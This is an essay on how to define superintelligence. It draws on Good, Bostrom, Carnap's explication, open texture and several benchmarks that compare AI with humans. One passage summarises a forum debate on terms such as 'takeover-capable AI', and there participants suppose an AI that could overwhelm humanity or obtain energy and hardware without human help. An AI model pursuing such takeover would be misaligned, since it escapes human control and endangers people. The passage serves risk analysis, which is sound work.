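# Defining superintelligence: agreement on cases, technical criteria and the human yardstick

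## What superintelligence means and what a definition must do

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect whose abilities far exceed human abilities in nearly every kind of mental work. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is the kind that would run on computers, and the two terms are nearly interchangeable because almost everyone who uses the word today has computers in mind. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, and to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. The word now appears in the names of companies and laboratories (Safe Superintelligence in 2024, Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025), in forecasts that give dates and in proposals for a ban. The people who use it share a rough idea of what it means but no definition exact enough to settle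 whether a given system qualifies, which probably explains some of their disagreement about how near superintelligence is.

### Good's definition and Bostrom's

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wanted the definition for an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity surpasses them at design. People designed that machine, so a better designer should be able to design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends on the word "all" in the definition, because it ensures that machine design is one of the activities at which the machine surpasses people.

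Later writers more often begin from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), which discusses AI as a means of enhancing human minds, quotes the book's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered this definition tentatively. He deliberately took no position on how such an intellect would be built or whether it would be conscious, because his subject was what might bring superintelligence about and what it might then do.

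The sentence works well as a rough characterization, but as a test for a particular system it leaves three terms unspecified. "Humans" could mean a typical adult, the leading specialist in each field, or a whole profession working together with its instruments. "Greatly" has no unit. "Virtually all domains of interest" allows some exceptions without limiting them, and does not settle whose interest counts. The choice of humans, the margin and the range of domains each need their own section, but Bostrom's own wordings already show how much the definition can vary. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) named "the best human brains" as the comparison. The 2014 book gives a second version thirty pages after the first. Wilks quotes this second version and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague.

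| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any man, however clever | far surpasses | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | much smarter | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014, first version | humans | greatly exceeds | virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom, 2014, second version | the best current human minds | greatly outperforms | many very general cognitive domains |

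These definitions do not pick out the same systems. A machine that is far better than an ordinary person at almost everything, but only about level with the leading specialist in each field, passes the first 2014 version on one natural reading and clearly fails the second. A machine that far outperforms every specialist in twenty broad fields but is hopeless in a dozen others fails the first version but might pass the second, which requires only "many" domains. It also fails Good's definition, as would a machine that lost to even one person at one intellectual activity.

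Bostrom knew his definitions were loose and mostly did not mind. When he defined one kind of superintelligence as a much faster human mind, he explained "much faster" as something like several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and was no more exact than that. This is reasonable for a book about possible causes and consequences.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related term used throughout this report, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Its definitions vary about as much as those of superintelligence. Erler and Müller observe that writers typically explain superintelligence as "more of the same", meaning a higher level of general human intelligence, so that a superintelligence in the strict sense would also be an AGI. Both are broader than the machines that already outperform everyone in a narrow domain. Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated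 Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which surpassed people at Go, chess and shogi, had at most what Bostrom calls domain-specific superintelligence.

### Cases and criteria

A word can be defined by a rule or by agreement on particular cases. "Game" is defined by cases. A child learns it from chess, football and hide-and-seek, and soon uses it correctly for activities nobody has pointed out before. Hardly anyone could state a rule that separates games from everything else, or needs to. But when people disagree about a new case, such as whether speculating in shares is a game, they have no agreed rule to settle it.

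"Prime number" works differently, because whether a number is prime depends on a rule and not on anyone's impression. A whole number greater than 1 is prime if nothing divides it evenly except 1 and itself. The number 91 looks prime to many people, but it isn't, because it equals 7 times 13. The rule also applies to numbers so large that no one will ever write them down. A technical criterion for superintelligence would likewise be a stated condition against which one could check a system without asking whether people would call it superintelligent.

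Even a perfectly sharp criterion can owe its exact wording to convenience. Many mathematicians once counted 1 as a prime number. Later mathematicians excluded it, in large part because this makes it simple to state a central theorem, that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way. If 1 were prime, each number would have endless breakdowns, because one could keep multiplying by 1.

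Good's and Bostrom's definitions are worded as criteria, but people apply them more as they apply the word "game", because filling in the blanks takes judgement, and that judgement relies on examples. A pocket calculator is not superintelligent, and neither is a chess program. The scientific community is a harder case because it can do things no individual can. In 1998 Bostrom excluded it, along with companies, because these are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he had allowed for a "collective superintelligence" composed of many smaller minds, such as an imaginary planet with Earth's present technology for communicating and coordinating and a million times its population. He still excluded actual scientific communities, but now because they were too weak. For a bigger example, such as the imaginary planet, the two reasons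 give opposite answers.

### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve its purposes, usually within a theory. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) describes two steps. One first clarifies the old concept informally, for instance by describing cases to which it clearly does and clearly does not apply, and then introduces the new concept by explicit rules. On this account, the work of defining a concept starts from agreement on cases and aims at a criterion.

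Carnap set four requirements for the new concept: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) quote them from his 1950 book on probability in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*. His favourite example was "fish", which once covered more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. In Carnap's account, as Justus (2011) recounts it in *Carnap on concept determination*, zoologists noticed that water-dwelling animals have little else in common, whereas those that are also cold-blooded vertebrates with gills throughout life share many other properties. They therefore built a new concept, *piscis*, around the second group. The new concept was less similar to the old one because it excluded whales, which everyone had been sure were fish. But it was more fruitful, by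 which Carnap meant that zoologists could make many more general statements that are true of the whole class.

All four requirements are matters of degree. Exactness requires rules of use clear enough to connect the concept with others in a system. The rules need not be mathematical and only have to improve on what came before. Similarity permits considerable differences between the old concept and the new one. For example, the scientific concept of fish excludes whales, which the everyday word once covered. Simplicity ranks last, and Carnap would use it only to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three requirements.

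The other stock example, heat, is more relevant to intelligence. People presumably began with a classification (warm, cold), moved to a comparison (warmer than) and arrived at a quantity (25 degrees). They then trusted the quantity over their own sensations. If a room feels colder to someone with a fever but the thermometer reading hasn't changed, nobody concludes that the thermometer is wrong. "Superintelligent" is a classification, and "more intelligent than" is a comparison. Several of the proposals in later sections try to attach a number to intelligence, such as a score over all computable tasks. But Carnap, as Justus notes, cautioned that some psychological concepts may have no adequate quantitative version, in which case one should look for a good comparison or classification instead. Intelligence is an obvious candidate for such a concept.

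Applied to superintelligence, the similarity requirement rules out any criterion that admits a pocket calculator or excludes a mind that far outclasses every living scientist, general and novelist at their own work. Exactness requires that two examiners with the same evidence reach the same verdict, which none of the four wordings in the table guarantees. Good's definition is surprisingly fruitful, since a striking conclusion follows from it in a few lines. Bostrom's "virtually all" makes his definition less fruitful, because machine design could, in principle, be one of the exceptions, so the same conclusion needs an extra premise. But his concept is closer to what people have in mind, since hardly anyone would refuse to call a vastly capable machine superintelligent over one lost contest.

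Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that this kind of trade is built into the method, since similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. P. F. Strawson had earlier raised a harsher version of the worry, writing that replacing a puzzling concept with a tidy one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, replies that many such problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears in a more exact language was never a real one. That reply seems good for whales but less convincing for superintelligence, because public hopes and fears attach to the vague concept, and a system could pass an exact test without being what anyone hoped for or feared.

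### What the definition is for

Carnap's method does not produce a single right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that no new concept is *the* correct replacement for an old one, and that several can coexist for different purposes. Justus gives an example from ecology. Ecologists had long talked about the "balance of nature", and in the twentieth century they defined it exactly in at least two ways. The first definition comes from the mathematics of dynamic systems. An ecosystem at equilibrium is stable if, for any chosen distance from equilibrium, a small enough disturbance never pushes the system beyond that distance. The second definition divides the average total biomass of the species in a community by the standard deviation of that total over time, so less fluctuation means more stability. The first is useful for proving theorems, but field ecologists can rarely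 apply it, because they usually lack accurate mathematical models of real ecosystems and, taken strictly, the condition requires watching the system indefinitely. They can calculate the second from a few seasons of measurements.

Definitions of advanced AI similarly serve different purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms and distinguishes three reasons for wanting one: to build the technology, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. A researcher defining a field's long-range goal can use an ideal that no one could ever compute. Forecasters, who fall roughly into the second group, need an event that observers could later agree had or had not happened by a given date, so "greatly exceeds" is too vague for them.

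Defining superintelligence is hardest for regulators. In many jurisdictions, courts read a legal term according to its widely shared ordinary meaning, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, so a legislature that borrows a specialist term does not automatically adopt the specialists' definition. Statutes can define their own terms, as a later section discusses. But legislatures have to choose their terms early, often before anyone understands the technology well, and even an exact criterion can fail. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. That threshold was simple to state and could be applied without asking anyone's opinion. But the government's aim was to keep serious computing power from its adversaries, and the number became a poor proxy for that as ordinary computers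 got faster. Officials had to revise it six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily less effective. A threshold for superintelligence based on an amount of computing power, or on one year's best test scores, could become outdated just as quickly. Unaided human ability changes much more slowly than chips do, which is one practical reason to keep measuring against people despite what that comparison leaves unspecified.

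## Why agreement on particular cases does not settle the concept

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1979 that "intelligent" has no defining criteria. In his view, as Sternberg (1985) reports in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, people have a prototype of an ideally intelligent person and count someone as intelligent to the extent that he or she resembles it. If he is right, two highly intelligent people can have little in common, because one may resemble the prototype in quick reasoning and the other in shrewd judgement of people. Many useful words, such as "chair" and "game", seem to work this way. The general theory owes much to papers that Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis published in the mid-1970s. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* describes it as a response to a perceived crisis over how to define word meanings.

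There is fairly good evidence that people share such a picture, at least within one culture. Sternberg asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and residents of New Haven, to list behaviour typical of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Each group produced more than a hundred items, and other volunteers from the same groups rated how well each item fitted the ideal. When Sternberg split each group's raters in half and compared the halves' ratings for intelligence, the reliability was between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. In a later experiment, people applied the same picture to strangers described only in made-up letters of recommendation.

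People apparently agree more on what an intelligent person is like than on what intelligence is. In 1921 the editors of a psychology journal asked experts to define intelligence and received 14 answers, among them the ability to think abstractly and the ability to adapt to new situations. *What is intelligence?* (Sternberg and Detterman, 1986) contains about two dozen more. A defender of definition by cases can therefore say that superintelligence needs no criterion either, because competent judges will recognize it when they meet it.

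### The argument against waiting for a verdict

The argument against this has four premises:

1. Nobody can point to an uncontested example of a superintelligence.
2. The people who judge a candidate will be less able than the candidate, if it qualifies.
3. People's verdicts about machine intelligence shift once a machine succeeds.
4. Some of the judges gain from a particular verdict.

None of the four is true of chairs, but if all four are true of superintelligence, people may agree about calculators and chess programs and still disagree about a new system. Even if they did agree about it, their agreement might not mean much.

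The lack of an example matters because examples let people find out later what a word refers to. People pointed to lumps of gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, describe, without endorsing or rejecting it, the common view that words like "gold" refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples, so that scientists can discover where the boundary lies. Nobody has a sample of superintelligence to investigate. Someone could offer human beings as the sample and describe superintelligence as more of the same, but they would then have to say more of what, and the answer would be a criterion.

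Neisser's prototype doesn't settle the concept of superintelligence, because it describes a person. In a 1981 survey by Sternberg and three colleagues, laypeople's prototype of an intelligent person included admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. It is hard to say whether a machine that outdoes everyone at science and business but never admits a mistake is close to that prototype.

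The problem of less able judges follows from the usual definition, since a superintelligence would far exceed its judges even in the subjects they were judging. A chess beginner who reads through one game by a strong club player and another by a world champion will probably see little difference, since both are full of moves the beginner would never have found. A panel of scientists might likewise see little difference between two machines' research programmes, even if one was brilliant and the other subtly wrong. A superintelligence would also far exceed people at persuasion, so convincing a panel would be weak evidence of anything else.

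Judges also differ in what they picture as intelligent. Buckley, Hyland and colleagues (2021) recount in *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers* that experts and laypeople in the 1981 survey both included verbal ability and problem-solving, but the experts added practical intelligence where the laypeople added social competence. Räty and Snellman (1992), in *Does Gender Make Any Difference?*, asked adults in a Finnish town to think of an intelligent person they knew. Among the men, 69% thought of a man, as did 57% of the women. Sternberg also warns that other cultures have quite different prototypes. These differences are modest for most purposes, but they mean that what "competent judges" conclude partly depends on who the judges are.

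Judgments about particular cases also change over time. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue's victory in 1997, after which it counted for much less in arguments about intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* adds the example of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with an unseen human and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. The test was the main benchmark for machine intelligence for decades, but when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025, the news drew little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once a machine acquires an ability, people dismiss that ability as mere mechanism in order to keep something distinctively human.

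A kinder explanation is that people learned something. Before 1997, one could reasonably think that anything able to play chess that well must also be able to think about other things. Deep Blue could not, so chess was a worse sign of general intelligence than it had seemed, and dropping it was a correction. Both explanations are probably true of some people, but they are hard to tell apart from outside because either way the accepted examples changed after the result. If someone had written down beforehand what winning at chess was supposed to show, it would be much easier to tell whether the later change was a correction or an excuse.

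The remaining premise concerns money and power. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival, and that such an announcement can move company valuations and trigger or postpone regulation. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on such a declaration, which an expert panel has had to verify since October 2025. An interested party's verdict may still be correct, but Aguilera Briones compares it to a safety standard that the regulated firm wrote for itself, which is suspect even if it is technically sound. This premise is the weakest of the four as an argument for criteria in particular, because interested parties can write criteria too, although a published criterion at least lets outsiders check the result.

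### A calculator, Deep Blue, science and a fast mind

Everyone agrees that a pocket calculator is not superintelligent, but they may have different reasons. One person excludes it because it can do only arithmetic, another because it follows rules without understanding them. Both reasons exclude every machine that is narrow and mechanical, so for a long time nobody had to choose between them. They lead to different conclusions about a machine that does nearly everything better than people but works as mechanically as a calculator. The first person has to call this machine superintelligent, and the second does not. Agreement about the calculator therefore does not settle whether this machine, which is the case people care about, is superintelligent.

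The same goes for Deep Blue, though some of today's confidence about it probably dates from after the match. In the Scientific American article, the author quotes a friend who suspects that most people in 1995, shown the AI of 2025, would have called it humanlike and perhaps superhuman. Nobody can test this, but if the friend is right, the verdict on a system depends on when people are asked.

Bostrom excluded the scientific community from superintelligence twice, first because it is not an intellect and later because it is too weak. The difference between these reasons matters in practice now that AI developers can run many copies of a program at once. It is unclear whether one system means a single line of reasoning, everything that runs the same code, or everything that one company owns. A million cooperating copies of an AI that together outdid all of human science would qualify if the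 scientific community is excluded only because it is too weak, but might not if it is excluded because it is not a single intellect.

A human mind running a thousand times faster than normal would get through an eight-hour working day in about 29 seconds and a forty-year career in about two weeks. That is probably fast enough for the kind of superintelligence that Bostrom defined by speed. But if the mind belongs to someone of average ability, some people will say that centuries of study would make up for any lack of talent. Others will say that a mediocre mathematician would remain mediocre even with unlimited time, and that superintelligence requires better thinking as well as more of it. (Bostrom calls minds that are better and not just faster "quality superintelligence".) People can disagree about whether to call this mind superintelligent even though the example leaves hardly any doubt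 about what it is like.

### Imagined examples, and wins that anyone can check

The lack of a real example may not matter much. Children learn "dragon" from pictures, and the volunteers in Sternberg's study described an ideal person none of them had met. Buckley and colleagues quote a definition of a prototype as "that instance (if there is one) which displays all the typical properties", where "if there is one" allows for a category whose best example doesn't exist. Nearly everyone would agree that a machine was superintelligent if within a month it had cured most diseases, won every lawsuit and designed better engines than any engineer.

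This reply succeeds for the extreme cases, which people can use to test any criterion, since one that excluded such a machine would be a bad one. It helps much less with the boundary, and the first systems that people seriously argue about may fall well short of curing most diseases in a month. The fast mind shows that people can disagree about an imagined case even when it is perfectly clear. People can also learn less from imagined examples than from real ones. Real whales had properties that nobody had put into the word "fish", so zoologists could discover that they belonged elsewhere. An imaginary machine has only the properties in its description, so people who agree that it is superintelligent are agreeing that anything fitting the description would be, which is already a rough criterion.

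The objection about weaker judges is stronger. People can often recognize an achievement they could not have produced. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that a position is checkmate. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take enormous effort, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Mathematicians can also write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step against fixed rules. They can then rely on the proof without following it, as long as they have checked that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant.

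In all of these examples, however, someone settled what counts as success before the machine began. The judge's own talent hardly matters because the judge is applying a criterion. That weak judges do well when they have one is a point in favour of criteria. But "nearly every kind of mental work" includes plenty of tasks that the examples leave out, such as devising a peace settlement, a theory of what causes recessions or a plan for reorganizing a hospital, where success has no clear test like checkmate. And a correct proof shows that one result is true, but not how broad the prover's abilities are.

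Some tasks fall in between. A chess beginner who cannot tell a champion's moves from a club player's can still see who wins when the two play each other. An investor who can't assess a business strategy can wait ten years and look at the profits. A judge might also ask whether any person can still improve on the machine's answer, a test discussed in a later section. Methods like these let weak judges assess much more than they could unaided, though waiting for results is a poor way to decide whether to switch a system on.

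### Open texture

Even if the judges were able, honest and consistent, their past verdicts could fail to cover a new case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this problem in 1945 and called it open texture. Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that came back from the dead. Nothing English speakers have done so far settles whether such a creature is an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species.

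Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can remove the vagueness by agreeing that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture in the same way, because they don't know what kind of case will raise the next doubt. Shapiro and Roberts borrow a real example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. "Mother" was once clear enough, because the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Then medical technology made it possible for three different women to do these things, and it became pointless to ask which was the real mother.

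"Superintelligent" has both problems. "Far above human ability" is vague, and someone could fix that by choosing a number. But the word also relies on abilities that usually occur together in people. A lawyer who can write an excellent brief can normally also remember what her client told her last week, so nobody has had to decide which ability makes her intelligent. A machine can have one without the other, much as technology separated the three roles of a mother. Whether such a machine is really superintelligent may have no better answer than who the real mother is.

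Adopting a criterion does not remove the problem. Waismann also used gold as an example, because gold seems to have an exact definition. He supposed that chemists defined it by its spectrum, the characteristic lines in the light it gives off, and then found a substance that passed every test for gold but also emitted a new kind of radiation. In a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann extends the point to any statement about material objects. A rule for prime numbers can cover every number in advance, but a rule for superintelligence has to apply to physical machines, and somebody may build one that nobody considered when writing the rule. A criterion can still settle the doubts that people foresee. Shapiro and Roberts say much the same of scientific and legal definitions, which make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand and may leave some open texture behind.

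*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann partly for seeming to think that only definitions draw boundaries. If shared habits of use can also draw them, "cat" and "chair" may have firmer boundaries than he supposed, because people have sorted cats and chairs for a very long time. Such habits can do little to fix the boundaries of "superintelligence", because nobody has had any practice in sorting superintelligent machines from others.

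### Is intelligence an essentially contested concept?

Some disputes over words continue even when everyone knows the facts, because people value different things. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie used the name "essentially contested concepts" for terms in politics, art and morality that competent users dispute endlessly. Aguilera Briones argues that intelligence shares several of the features Gallie listed: the word expresses approval, it covers something with many parts, new cases can change its use, and rival users know that others contest it and exploit that disagreement.

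*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) independently supports the claim about approval. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means that it is worth having, so deciding which abilities count partly means deciding which ones matter. The paper gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at "economically valuable work" and so implies that other work is less valuable. Deciding whether to count physical tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, also partly means deciding whether they matter.

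Superintelligence fits this feature less well. Many people who use the word fear what it describes, and someone can grant that a machine is superintelligent while wishing nobody had built it. Calling a machine superintelligent still credits it with an ability, but doesn't straightforwardly praise an achievement, as calling something a "work of art" or a "democracy" usually does.

Gallie also required the rivals to share an exemplar, an original case that all of them acknowledge and claim to be following. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether intelligence meets this condition. It plausibly does, at least loosely, because all sides accept that human beings at their best are intelligent, even if they would name different people as examples. Superintelligence does not, for the same reason that it lacks an uncontested example. The people who argue about it may therefore be using one word for several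 concepts, in which case the obvious remedy is a separate word for each. Aguilera Briones draws a more cautious conclusion, that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not by itself end the disagreement. This seems right, and it requires only a partial fit with Gallie's conditions.

### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

People who study the risks of advanced AI have tried adding new terms, but they disagreed about which to use. On an online forum where many of them write, one participant proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is vastly smarter than the whole of humanity. The participant feared that building such a system would probably kill everyone unless its goals fell within a narrow range, and so wanted a term that couldn't refer to anything weaker. But people had begun to use "superintelligence" for systems that were remarkably good at certain coding tasks and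 still unreliable at much else. The participant thought it futile to defend a simple word that others wanted for a more common purpose, and preferred a clumsy name that nobody else would want to use.

One reply was that the plain word already had the strong meaning, that almost no one had used it for mere superiority at particular tasks until very recently, and that specialists should not surrender a good term at the first sign of pressure. Someone else accepted that "superintelligence" was the right word historically but saw marketing wearing it down. (In Hofstadter's examples the standard rises as machines improve. Here, it was apparently falling.)

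A different participant objected to "overwhelming". Whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as on the AI's intelligence, so a moderately superhuman system might succeed only if the world was careless. This participant also wanted to separate AI that people could not hope to control from AI that could merely build such a successor, because the two call for different precautions. The proposer replied that the dependence on defences was an advantage, because the aim was to avoid an unfriendly AI that could overwhelm the world, and stronger defences were one way to do that. Others suggested "takeover-capable AI", or a threshold at which an AI could obtain energy and hardware without further human help. The participant who suggested this threshold thought it more exact than "human-level", since computers of the 1950s were already superhuman at arithmetic but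 hopeless at chess.

The commenters chose to take part, so the thread is not a representative survey. But they have read many of the same books and share much of their vocabulary, so they would probably agree more easily than legislators or the public. None of them doubted that an AI vastly smarter than all of humanity would be a superintelligence. They disagreed about how much less would qualify, and about whether to define the term by the AI's ability or by what it could do to the world. One commenter thought the important distinction was between an AI smarter than any human and an AI smarter than humanity as a whole.

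## Which humans a superintelligence is compared with

People differ so much in ability that "far above human ability" means little without specifying which people. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) lists culture, upbringing, education and access to tools among the things that vary, and concludes that "human-level intelligence" has no well-defined reference point. This is less of a problem for defining superintelligence than for defining AGI, because a system that outperformed every person and every organization at everything would qualify whichever humans it was compared with. But the choice matters for weaker systems, which will presumably come first. Existing definitions use at least six reference populations, from a typical adult to the whole of humanity.

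### From the median adult to the best specialist

The typical adult is mostly a standard for AGI. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard somewhat higher, at the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". If the "humans" in Bostrom's first 2014 definition are typical adults too, a machine that was merely competent at every profession would count as superintelligent. A competent radiologist is far better than the median adult at reading X-rays, and a competent programmer is far better at programming.

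*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares most systems with adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of these adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and the paper reserves the term ASI for general systems at the Superhuman level.

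Restricting the comparison to skilled adults can change a rating considerably. Suppose a million people in some country play chess, 20,000 of them enter tournaments, and only 1,000 people, all of them tournament players, can beat a certain program. The program is better than 99.9% of people who play chess but only 95% of people who play in tournaments, so it is Exceptional if "skilled" covers everyone who plays and Expert if it covers only tournament players. Morris and colleagues seem to switch between populations themselves. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, and by the framework's rule the comparison should be with people who can.

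At the Superhuman level, a system is compared only with the best person at each task, so it no longer matters who counts as skilled. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is Superhuman in the framework because it does this better than the world's top scientists. Deep Blue is only Exceptional, despite its win over Kasparov, while the later chess program Stockfish is Superhuman.

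No one person is the best at everything, so a general system at this level has to outdo a composite of thousands of people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets almost the same standard, performance at or above the level of top experts on essentially all human cognitive tasks. It notes that only a large collection of such experts would have this kind of intelligence. But it uses this standard to define "full" AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise. Two people who agree on every fact about a machine could therefore label it differently, one as AGI and the other as superintelligence.

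### Each person, or everyone together

A petition from the Future of Life Institute, discussed in a later section, describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human individually or all of them working together. The strongest weightlifter in a gym may still be unable to lift what the others can lift together. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the petition alongside a comment by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute. Tegmark asks readers to imagine an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people together, and says that it "would certainly count". He does not rule out anything less, so his example fits both readings of the petition.

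If "together" means the best that people could achieve in any combination, a system that outperforms everyone together also outperforms each person, since one person working alone is one of those combinations. The reverse doesn't hold. The gap between the two standards depends on the task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against some 50,000 people who voted over the internet on their side's moves, so a crowd evidently adds little in chess. The gap is much larger for designing an airliner, which no individual could do alone.

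The difference also affects Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. His machine surpasses "any man", but large teams design advanced machines. A machine better than any one designer may still be worse than the team that built it, in which case it could not yet design a better successor by itself. Good could reply that people would run many copies of the machine as a team. That may well be right, but it is an assumption that his definition doesn't include.

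The petition's wording has another ambiguity, which people seem to notice less. A system could rank just below the leading specialists in each of 1,000 fields. Hardly anyone leads in more than one or two fields, so the system would beat almost anyone in at least 998 of them. It would then outperform every human on essentially all tasks, even though it was not the best at any of them. To exclude this system, the wording would have to require a superintelligence to beat, on nearly every task, whoever is best at that task.

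Totals can mislead in a similar way. At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted early versions of "true superintelligence" within a couple of years. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* quotes him adding that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside. He offered this as a forecast. It would not work as a definition, because enough copies of a mediocre program might together hold most of the world's intellectual capacity without being able to solve any problem that a good human team can't.

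### Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues chose large groups as their standard partly because of how AI systems run. A single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so it is hard to say whether it should be compared with a person or an organization. They avoid the question by requiring an ASI to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. By a "collective" they mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve if it recruited from the entire human population, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. The definition therefore covers both tasks that one person can do alone, such as playing chess, and tasks that need a team, such as building an airliner.

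They then point out that human ability depends on tools and education as well as brains, which complicates every comparison with people. A doctor with antibiotics and a scanner can do far more than any doctor of 1800, though doctors' brains have hardly changed. The human standard therefore rises as technology improves, and a system that exceeds it in one decade may fall short in the next. In the extreme case, people could handle any task by building a superintelligence and giving it the task. They would then match any machine at anything, so nothing could count as superintelligent.

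To prevent this, Genewein and colleagues specify the opponents. An ASI must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of:

- tens of thousands of well-coordinated people, each at expert level;
- working for ten years on a single problem or task;
- with the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, that were available in 2010.

The system must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would have about a year. Such groups are roughly the size of an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. If 20,000 experts took part, they would put in 200,000 years of work. Genewein and colleagues judge that even this would not be enough for the group to build an ASI first. (They also consider defining ASI as a system that people can no longer improve on, an idea that a later section takes up, but they prefer the version with the experts.)

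Much of this is arbitrary, but some of the arbitrary choices don't matter. Few systems would beat 20,000 experts at nearly everything and lose to 50,000, because most problems stop benefiting from extra people well before that. The year 2010 is convenient because it predates modern AI tools, but 2008 would work equally well. Genewein and colleagues say the numbers give their concept "a bit more flavor" and that their purposes don't require very precise thresholds. They picture intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI lie far apart.

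The proposal also freezes the humans' technology at 2010 but not the machine's, which could change a verdict by giving the machine credit for work that people did later. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, held about 70,000 entries in 2010 and now holds more than 200,000. A system that had learned from the larger archive might beat the 2010 group mainly because biologists had kept working after that year.

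The time limit is also a problem because greater ability cannot shorten some tasks. A trial that follows patients for five years could not be finished in a tenth of the time, even by a vastly better designer. One could treat such tasks as exceptions, which "virtually all" permits, or count only the time spent thinking.

The definition also assumes that tens of thousands of experts, given ten years from 2010, could not have built a superintelligence. The history of AI supports this, since by 2020 the field had produced GPT-3, an impressive text generator that was unreliable at simple arithmetic. But the field was not one perfectly coordinated group with a single goal, and if such a group could have succeeded, the original problem would return. The assumption is probably true, and choosing an earlier year would make it safer.

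### People who have AI to help them

A superintelligence can be required to outperform people who use the latest AI, rather than people whose technology is fixed at some date. Altman arrived at this idea after trying a simpler one. In September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he said that AI making scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like something one could properly call superintelligence. But it is hard to tell which discoveries humans cannot make. Genewein and colleagues mention a formal proof that AI proposed for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Mathematicians had not proved the conjecture on their own, but nobody knows whether they would have done so given another twenty years.

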